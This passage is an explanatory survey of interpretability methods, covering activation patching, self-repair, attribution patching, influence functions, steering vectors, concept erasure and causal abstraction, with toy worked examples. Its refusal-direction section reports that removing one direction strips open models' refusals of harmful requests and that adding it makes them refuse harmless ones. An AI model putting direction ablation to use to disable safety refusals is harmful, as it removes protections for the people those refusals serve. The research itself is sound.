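A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes what distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. In the toy network, mean ablation is a dose of 0 and zero ablation a dose of −1. In a real model the dose varies from pair to pair. Because the formula divides by Δ, the same replacement can be a very large dose for a pair whose two activations are nearly equal. Averaging ablation effects over a dataset therefore mixes interventions of very different strengths.

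### Necessary or sufficient

Patching can go in either direction. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda read as a test of whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the clean values of a and b are 1, the corrupted values are 0, and the output is the product a · b, which acts as an AND gate. Denoising a alone has no effect, because b is still 0, but noising a alone changes the output from 1 to 0. If the output is instead the larger of a and b, which acts as an OR gate, denoising a alone restores the output to 1, and noising a alone has no effect. A researcher who uses only one test will miss one of these two kinds of circuit.

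Finding that a component is sufficient also reveals little about earlier components. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuit, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Denoising that neuron alone restores the answer, because the neuron's saved value comes from a run in which everything before it was clean. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against going from "patching these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism". The second claim also implies that the components are necessary and that no others could produce the behaviour, and the experiment establishes neither.

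Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the exact gap between the two directions:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = y(clean) − y(corrupted, with a clean) − y(clean, with a corrupted) + y(corrupted)

For the AND gate, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. It measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is zero if the later computation is linear between the four runs. Otherwise, it can grow with how far the component moves, how far the rest of the model's state moves, and the curvature of the later computation.

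How much the direction matters therefore depends on the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's attention heads by both effects. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. They also used indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it differed more. The correlation was lower still in larger models, at 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 for a task about ranges of years in GPT-2 XL. Two careful studies of the same model could therefore produce quite different lists of important heads.

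Patching one component at a time also does not show what happens when two change together. Suppose head A feeds head B. Patching A makes B recompute from A's new output, while patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither experiment shows B's effect when A has changed and B is set to a value it would not have computed from A's new output.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much patching components one at a time can miss. A cubic polynomial in the outputs of five components has 56 coefficients. If the connections between the components are linear, patching each component separately determines only 16 independent combinations of those coefficients. Changing component A and then measuring component B's effect again can reveal interactions that separate patches miss. On one connection in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, changing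 A altered B's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a replication on 24 new prompts gave a similar result. For that pair, the single-component measurement still holds after A is changed, although the comparison with control heads was inconclusive and Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

### Self-repair

The same IOI circuit contains the best-known case where effects measured separately do not predict the combined effect. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the margin between the correct and the competing name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

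This compensation, known as self-repair, makes ablation underestimate the importance of both groups of heads. The name movers look unimportant because the backups replace them, and a backup looks unimportant because removing it alone has little effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find the same pattern in their interaction term, which is negative for the backup heads. Compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier study in which later components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, leaving about 30% for ablation to detect.

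Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating twice. They remove a known set of components S and then score every other component u by how much more it matters afterwards:

score(u) = size of u's ablation effect without S − size of u's ablation effect with S present

On IOI, a randomly chosen documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. The result depends on removing the right heads. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The method requires S as an input, so it can complete a partly known circuit but cannot find one from scratch.

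Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the ablation activates them. Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with seven to nine billion parameters, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the model's total effect on the verdict. They set these core neurons to a range of doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. Most of the results lay close to a straight line:

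contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of those, meaning that the direction contributed more as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. On this account, the ablation moves the later component along a line it already followed, rather than switching on a new behavior.

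The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. For example, a component with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 in the intact model, where λ = 1, so a test there would class it as dormant. At λ = 0 it contributes 2, although the coupling was there throughout. In seven of the ten IOI heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test this way, the contribution changes linearly with λ, always with a negative slope.

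The response is linear only for doses between −1 and +1, and the evidence comes from IOI and one other task, which has a one-word answer. Nobody knows whether self-repair works the same way in longer generated text. Varying the dose in small steps there would show whether the response stays linear or jumps at a threshold.

### Replacing the intervention with a gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component on each prompt. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, but a single MLP layer of a large model has tens of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

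effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∂y/∂a

Attribution patching is a first-order approximation of activation patching, with the difference between the two activations as the step. It needs one forward pass on each prompt to get the activations and one backward pass to get the derivatives for every component.

In the toy network, patching a from 0 to 3 in the corrupted run raises y from 0 to 4. The table compares this true effect with the estimates.

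| Method | Calculation for a | Result for a | Result for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | y(3, 0) − y(0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at corrupted input | 3 · 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at clean input | 3 · 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 · 4/3 | 4 | 0 |

Every method gives b an effect of zero, even though b predicts y perfectly. For a, attribution patching estimates an effect of zero when it takes the gradient at one end and overestimates the effect by half when it takes the gradient at the other, because each gradient gives the function's slope on only one side of the bend.

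Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the straight path between the two values:

(a_clean − a_corrupt) · ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂a dt, with the derivative taken at a_corrupt + t(a_clean − a_corrupt)

Here the slope is 0 for the first third of the path and 2 for the rest, so its average is 4/3. If only one component moves, the integral equals the patching effect exactly, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, each of which requires another backward pass.

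In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) moved activations along the directions of sparse autoencoder features in four models to test how large a change a single gradient can predict. For steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the gradient predicted the result almost exactly. For steps scaled to a feature's highest observed activation, it still predicted the right sign for nearly every feature. At five times that size, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half in most cases. When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of the cases where the ablation had any effect.

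### Dividing an output into shares

Integrating separately for every component takes a lot of compute, so a faster version moves all of them from corrupted to clean together and integrates along that path. If the components interact, this no longer estimates the effect of patching each one alone. For the AND gate a · b, the derivative with respect to a is b, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path and averages ½. Each component therefore gets ½, and together they account for the whole change from 0 to 1. But patching a alone has an effect of 0 in the corrupted run, where b is 0, and 1 in the clean run, where b is 1.

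Shapley values, from game theory, also give ½ here. They average a component's effect over every order of switching the components from corrupted to clean. With two components there are two orders, so a component's Shapley value is halfway between its denoising and noising effects. In the toy network, a's effect is 4 and b's is 0 in either order. The number of subsets to test doubles with each added component, so the SHAP family of methods, which applies Shapley values to machine-learning models, often approximates them.

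Layerwise relevance propagation, which the R-lens borrowed from, starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer, fixed rules divide the output among the inputs so that the total stays the same. In the toy network at (3, 3), a rule that divides the output in proportion to the inputs' contributions and ignores the constant −1 assigns all 4 to a. This matches the patching effect only by coincidence, because relevance propagation makes no comparison with a counterfactual. If the constant were +1, the output would be 8 and the same rule would assign all 8 to a, though setting a to 0 would lower the output by only 6. The rules can still improve estimates of patching effects, and a method called relevance patching uses them in place of the gradient in the attribution patching formula.

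For a linear function, several of these methods are the same calculation. If f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + c, then SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient times the change in input all assign input j the amount

wⱼ (xⱼ − baselineⱼ)

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, confirmed this on a linear classifier that predicts the sentiment of film reviews from sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. They then trained a small nonlinear classifier, on which the methods can differ. The methods' rankings of 116 features still correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects of changing those features in GPT-2. No method reliably predicted the direction of the effects.

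The agreement between these methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies causes correctly. But the low correlation with measured effects does not clearly count against SHAP, because the attributions explained the classifier's output, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". Some of the mismatch may come from the classifier. Applying SHAP directly to GPT-2's preference would be a fairer test.

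Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. When they added a phrase expressing sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, close to chance.

### Influence functions

The component under study can also be a training example. The counterfactual is then a model trained without that example, and the direct experiment is to train the model again. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from statistics to modern neural networks in 2017, estimate the result with derivatives. Suppose training minimises the average loss over n examples. If L(z) is the loss on example z, removing z changes an output y by approximately

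(1/n) ∇y · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product H⁻¹∇L(z)/n estimates how far the weights would move, and multiplying it by ∇y gives the estimated change in output. Attribution patching also multiplies a gradient by a displacement, but it computes the displacement exactly, from the two activations.

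Suppose a model with one weight is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising half the squared error. The weight is then their average, 4. Removing the 10 lowers it to 2, a change of −2. In the formula, H is 1 and the gradient of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Dividing by the number of data points gives an estimated change of −6/4 = −1.5.

For a language model, H would have billions of rows, so researchers must approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training reached a single well-defined minimum, which is generally not true of large models. Ferrando and colleagues report doubts that the established methods for tracing outputs to training data are practical, mainly because they require so much computation, but they also describe newer versions that run on large generative models.

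### Bounding the error

Properly checking an influence estimate requires retraining the model. Checking an attribution patching estimate takes only one more run, but a large model has too many components to check them all. No one can yet guarantee, with a practical amount of compute, how far each estimate for a large model is from the true effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, begin with the next term of the approximation. For a patch that changes the activation by δ,

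error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H now holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. One extra backward pass yields the quadratic term. It reflects everything the later layers do with the patch, so a component's own curvature is no substitute. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 across three model families and were almost uncorrelated.

Adding this term and splitting large patches into five smaller steps works very well on some tasks. On IOI, it reduced the error for the five most important components from 18% to 3% in GPT-2 and from 20% to 3.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. On factual recall in the same Llama model, the error fell only from 53% to 49%. In Pythia-410M, a small model, the correction without sub-steps raised the error from 22% to 47%. Integrated gradients with ten steps was about as accurate as the five-step correction on most of the smaller models. Zhang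 and Wang estimate that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of eight billion parameters or more.

Dividing the size of the quadratic term by the size of the original estimate also gives a score for flagging components whose estimates may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of the flagged components had errors that large.

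The toy network shows how the score can fail. At the clean input, the slope is 2 and the second derivative is 0, so the estimate of 6 gets a perfect reliability score although the true effect is 4. A smooth function can produce the same mistake if it is nearly straight at one end of a patch and bends further along, so the problem can still occur even though the theory excludes sharp bends like this one and most current models use smooth activation functions.

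Zhang and Wang prove a bound on the remainder, but it contains a constant describing how quickly the curvature changes along the patch. When they estimated this constant from three points on each path, the bound held for 82% of the tested cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma 2 2B. The bound is still useful with an estimated constant, but it is not guaranteed to hold.

Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt the estimates for many components have errors of the same sign. They patch a small representative sample of neurons, shift the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the sample's median error, and use the remaining computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered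 the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, it lowered the error by 14% to 18% while measuring only 1% of the neurons.

The sample has to be representative. Using the median error of the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Corrections learned on some prompts don't always transfer to others. They cut the error in estimates of components' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% on indirect object identification (IOI) in Qwen2.5-7B.

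A random sample can also bound the typical error, but it is much less useful for bounding the worst one. In Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and a small sample could easily miss all four. A method that solved the problem would have to give a range for each estimate and show, by exact patching of components it had not used, that the ranges contain the true effects as often as claimed. It would have to do so on models much larger than 32 billion parameters and on prompts that differ by more than a name or a word, where the curvature matters most. Even then, the ranges would apply to components patched one at a time, which, because of self-repair, can reveal little about the effect of removing several together.

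## Why a direction that detects a concept may not control it

Steering is a simpler intervention than activation patching, which takes its replacement values from another run. In steering, a researcher adds a fixed direction to the activations and observes how the output changes. The direction usually comes from activations recorded without any intervention. People often use "the direction" of a concept to mean any of three different vectors. A probe's weights are the direction that best detects the concept. The difference between class means is the average change in the activation when the concept is present. A steering vector is a direction that changes behaviour when added.

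### Filters and patterns

Suppose that activations with the concept follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ₁, and those without it a Gaussian with mean μ₀. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how strongly the coordinates vary together. The best detector compares how probable an activation h is under the two distributions:

log p(h | concept) − log p(h | no concept) = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

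The terms that are quadratic in h cancel because the classes share Σ. What remains is a linear probe with weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The probe is therefore the mean difference multiplied by Σ⁻¹, which can change it substantially. For example, if Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and the mean difference is (1, 0), the concept shifts only the first coordinate, but the probe is about (2.78, −2.22).

The large negative weight cancels noise. The two coordinates share much of their random variation, so subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first reduces the standard deviation within each class from 1 to 0.6, while the gap between the class means stays at 1. If the classes are equally common, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. But adding the probe to an activation also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept never changes, by 2.22.

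Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes one channel that records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get equally large weights, even though the second contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used the weights to locate the signal could operate in the wrong place.

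Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal, from a pattern, the vector that describes how the signal appears in the data. For a single signal, multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data gives the pattern, up to scale. Here that turns the filter (2.78, −2.22) back into a multiple of the pattern (1, 0).

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every feature. The encoder vector is used to compute how active the feature is, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends the encoder vector for detecting a concept and the decoder vector for constraining how a model relies on it. The two vectors coincide only if all the directions in the dictionary are perpendicular.

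### The direction that later layers respond to

The best steering vector may be neither the filter nor the pattern. Both come from the distribution of activations, but the effect of steering depends on what later layers compute. A small step of fixed length raises an output most when it follows the output's gradient. The table continues the two-coordinate example and shows how much a step of length 1 raises three possible outputs.

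| Output computed from h | Along the mean difference | Along the probe | Along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 0.78 | 1 |
| h₁ − 0.8h₂ | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| h₁ + 2h₂ | 1 | −0.47 | 2.24 |

If later layers cancel the noise just as the probe does, the probe is the best steering vector. If they add the second coordinate instead, steering along the probe can push the output the wrong way.

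The mean difference is a safer choice than the probe because, when the output is a linear function of the activation, adding the full mean difference changes the output by exactly the difference between the two classes' average outputs. Adding the probe direction does not guarantee this. However, the mean difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts, such as length if the harmful prompts in a dataset are also longer. In the toy network, it is (3, 3), which includes b even though the output does not depend on b.

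Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between the two vectors:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

When λ is small, this direction is close to the probe, and as λ grows it approaches the mean difference. In the example above, the direction is proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8), so the second coordinate shrinks relative to the first as λ grows. They measured detection and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They also adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. Otherwise, a direction could have steered better only because it was applied more strongly.

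Detection worked best when λ was close to the average variance within a class. At those values, a random example with the concept scored higher than one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. That gain shrank or vanished when the texts used for probing and steering matched. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

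Researchers also have to convert the two kinds of vector differently when moving them between models. If a matrix M approximately converts model A's activations into model B's, a steering vector v becomes Mv. A probe w becomes Nᵀw, where N is the map in the opposite direction, from B to A. With these conversions, probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance performance, while mean-difference steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. Steering lost more in 11 of 12 comparisons, though Sadeghi and Becker note that part of the loss may come from imperfect maps.

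### The refusal direction

The best-known steering vector controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged activations over harmful and harmless instructions and took the difference. They used it in two ways:

steering: h_new = h + αv

projection: h_new = h − (r · h) r

Here α sets the strength, and r is v rescaled to length 1. Projection removes whatever amount of the direction is present, so it changes each activation by a different amount. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

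This success depended on interventions as well as passive data. Arditi and colleagues used class means to compute a candidate direction for every layer and for several token positions, then kept the one that worked best when they added or removed it on a separate set of prompts.

Later work showed that the title is an overstatement. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, requests with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests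 together. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for more details.

Removing the directions revealed the differences between them more clearly than pushing along them did. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusal much more broadly. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a style or subject. Pushing along any of the directions may work through the shared features, which would explain why different directions have the same effect.

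*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) optimised directions for their effect on the model. In most models tested, these directions induced refusal slightly better than the mean difference did.

### Erasing a concept

The choice between filter and pattern matters even more when researchers remove a concept to test whether the model needs it. In the two-coordinate example, projecting out the probe direction turns the mean difference (1, 0) into about (0.39, 0.49), so a new probe can still tell the classes apart with 59% accuracy. Projecting out the mean difference leaves only the second coordinate, which is the same for both classes.

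*LEACE* (2023) proves the general rule for the convex losses that researchers normally use to train linear probes. Linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. The "if" direction holds because replacing a probe's scores within each class with their average never raises a convex loss. When the class means are equal, that average is the same for every class, so the probe can't beat a constant guess.

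Many edits make the means equal. The method in *LEACE*, which has the same name, finds the one that changes the activations least on average. For two classes it can be written as

h_new = h − (g · (h − mean)) d

where d is the mean difference and g is the probe, rescaled so that g · d = 1. It measures with the filter and subtracts along the pattern. In the example, g is (1, −0.8), and the edit replaces the first coordinate with its best guess from the second, apart from the class difference. The average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for plain projection around the mean. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that plain projection is the special case in which the activations have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance.

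Making two groups' means equal does not remove all the information that distinguishes them. Suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but a score of −1 still identifies the second group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can rank the groups better than chance even after linear erasure.

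Nonlinear layers can recover a concept after it has been linearly erased. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, a linear erasure method, at a middle layer of a vision model while training it to classify birds. A new linear probe trained at that layer to tell land backgrounds from water did little better than chance. But a nonlinear probe almost always ranked the two backgrounds correctly, and linear probes worked again within two layers. The information had moved from the means of the activations into their covariances, where later layers could still use it. So if a model's behaviour survives linear erasure, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

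### Scores for choosing features

Sparse autoencoders provide thousands of directions, called features, and researchers often choose which ones to edit by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested whether this correlation predicts the effect of the edit. In one example, which they chose afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

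One study used a linear probe that related a feature's activity to the output to predict what removing that single feature would do. When the removal had any effect, the probe predicted its sign in only 17% to 35% of cases, while the output's gradient was right in more than 90%. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token, where many features were never active, so it could not predict any effect from removing those features at earlier positions.

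The probe also overestimated effects. For features chosen for their large probe coefficients, the coefficients were typically more than 100 times as large as the effects of small steering steps. Guo and colleagues trace part of the error to two weaknesses of regression that also affect the tuned lens. A fitted slope can differ from the local slope, and it includes the effects of anything that varies with the feature. The rest of the error arises because removing a feature is a larger edit on some prompts than on others, and the model's sensitivity may vary with the size of the edit.

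The errors affected which features a researcher would choose. For each task, Guo and colleagues selected up to ten features by their estimated causal effect and removed them on new prompts. Removing these features had a larger average effect than removing sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination of model and task. They also did better than sets chosen by a score that accounts for dependence between features in three of the four models.

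Guo and colleagues also prove that data collected without intervening on a network cannot, in general, determine how changing a direction would affect the output. In the toy network, a always equals b, so adding k(a − b) to the output leaves the data unchanged. But with that term added, raising a alone changes the output by an extra k per unit. Because k can be any number, the same data are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative.

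How much this proof matters in practice depends on how much the data vary. Each group in the study had at most eleven prompts, which span at most ten directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so almost every edit pointed mostly outside those directions. A larger and more varied set of prompts would leave fewer directions unexplored, but it would not fix the probe's other errors.

### Pushing activations where text never puts them

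A large steering step may push activations outside their natural range. Suppose the toy network had a second unit that added 5 · ReLU(a − b − 1) to the output. Because a equals b in the data, this unit would never be active. Raising a from 3 to 5 while b stays at 3 would activate it, and it would contribute 5 of the output of 13. The experiment would then measure a mechanism that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour.

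*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) makes the broadest version of this objection. It proves that adding a random vector almost surely moves activations outside the set that prompts can produce. This alone doesn't show that steering disrupts the model, because prompts are discrete and their activations are separate points, so even a tiny, harmless change would miss all of them. The important questions are how far the edited activation lies from natural ones and whether later layers still process it normally. *Why Steering Works* (2026) accounts for distance in its model of steering by assuming that the language model's competence declines as stronger steering moves activations further from natural ones.

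One possible remedy is to steer along a curved path instead of a straight line. If the activations for the days of the week lie around a ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where no day lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted a surface to the activations for questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and steered along it. The outputs moved smoothly from one answer to the next, while straight-line steering took them far from the model's usual range of outputs. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same contrast when it steered a model's predictions from one distribution of numbers to another. This method works best for concepts with an order that a researcher can trace, and it is less clear what path leads from compliance to refusal.

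Another reply is to compare the steering vector with a random one that disturbs the model equally. Sadeghi and Becker steered models toward "unknown" on factual questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random vector with the same effect on neutral text. General damage therefore explains only a small part of the result. However, Sadeghi and Becker matched the vectors only on neutral text, so the steering vector could still disturb the questions more than the random one does.

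### Predicting what will work

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the mean difference moves behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. Steering only along the directions in which the model's response curves most sharply reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. Removing these directions from the steering vector barely changed the vector's direction or length, but typically cut the response's curvature along it to a quarter. But finding them requires derivatives of the model's output, which passive data do not contain.

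Some measurements taken without steering the model can still help predict how well steering will work. A steering vector is an average of many differences between paired activations, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that it works better when the individual differences point the same way. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the best direction varies between regions of activation space, so a single average may work poorly in all of them. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines whether the activations used to build a vector can predict its success, and considers measures of how cleanly the two classes of activations separate.

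The proof by Guo and colleagues applies to all of these measures. In the toy network, the classes differ only by (3, 3), so the agreement is perfect and the separation complete, yet b has no effect. If such measures work in language models, training must produce some regularity that makes them work, such as a tendency for models to use what they represent consistently. No one has established that regularity or found its limits. To test the measures convincingly, researchers would need to choose a score in advance, compute it from activations alone on new models and concepts, and compare its predictions with measured effects. They would also need to include decoys like b, which separate the classes just as well but have no effect.

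## Matching a network to an algorithm: causal abstraction

A steering experiment can show that a direction changes a model's behaviour without showing what the model normally computes. Causal abstraction starts from a guess about the computation itself. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named intermediate variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing any of those parts has the same result as changing the matching variable:

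translate(network after intervention i) = algorithm after the matching intervention

Here "translate" means converting the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. Researchers have used the same theory to relate detailed and coarse descriptions of the weather. In interpretability, it is the main candidate for a theory that covers the other methods.

### Swapping one variable

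*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the test with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y, stores S at some location L, and then outputs S + z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network and the algorithm both output 6.

The researcher runs the base input again, replacing the activation at L with the one from a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, the same swap sets S to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves z at 3, so if L holds S, the network must output 9 + 3 = 12. The output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if L held only x, and 15 if L held the total of all three numbers.

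This swap is an interchange intervention. It differs from ordinary activation patching because the algorithm predicts the exact output for every pair of inputs.

One successful swap proves little. A network that stored y + z at L would output 1 + 11 = 12 as well, because each source number happens to be 3 larger than its base number. With the source (4, 5, 9), the hypothesis S = x + y still predicts 12, while y + z predicts 15. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

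IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output / all swaps tested

If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. Guessing scores about 50% on a yes-or-no task. Even a tiny task with four input slots and three possible shapes in each has 81 inputs, 6,561 swaps of one variable and 531,441 joint swaps of two variables from separate sources, so researchers can only test a sample of swaps for a language model.

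*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares rival algorithms of this kind in a GPT-2 Small model trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Three of the algorithms each start by adding a different pair, and another adds all three numbers at once. The algorithm that adds all three at once had perfect IIA at every layer. This is weaker evidence for that algorithm than a perfect score suggests, because a layer that still held the three numbers separately could get the same score. If the swap replaced all three, the network would output the source's total.

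The original hypothesis has the same weakness. A location that holds x and y but not their sum passes every test for S, because the swap replaces both x and y.

### Learning which subspace to swap

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, and then no choice of neurons is the right location for it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes the AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the units sum to more than 1.8, which is correct for all four input pairs.

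If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping the first input in the algorithm gives 1 AND 1, which is true. In the network, the hidden states are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Swapping the first unit gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". But if the researcher first rotates the hidden states back by 20 degrees, to (0, 1) and (1, 1), swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

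Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. For one variable, the swap is

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

where P projects onto the subspace that is supposed to hold the variable. The researcher chooses the layer and the number of dimensions. Gradient descent then adjusts the subspace until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

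Geiger and his co-authors tried this on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation: (w = x) = (y = z). The obvious algorithm computes the two inner equalities first. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces that matched this algorithm on every swap, while searching over groups of neurons gave a match on at most 60% of swaps. An alternative algorithm that only stores w for later matched on about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. These figures come from the swaps used to train the rotation and are the best of three runs.

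The second experiment shows why a perfect score needs a follow-up. The researchers used a version of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. The researchers then searched inside that subspace for the identity of one word and could swap it with 97% to 98% accuracy. The subspace therefore stored both words, though it had looked like it stored the relation between them. On the equality task, the same follow-up scored about 51%, so that network seems to represent the relation w = x without keeping w available in the same subspace.

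### Patching, ablation and steering as special cases

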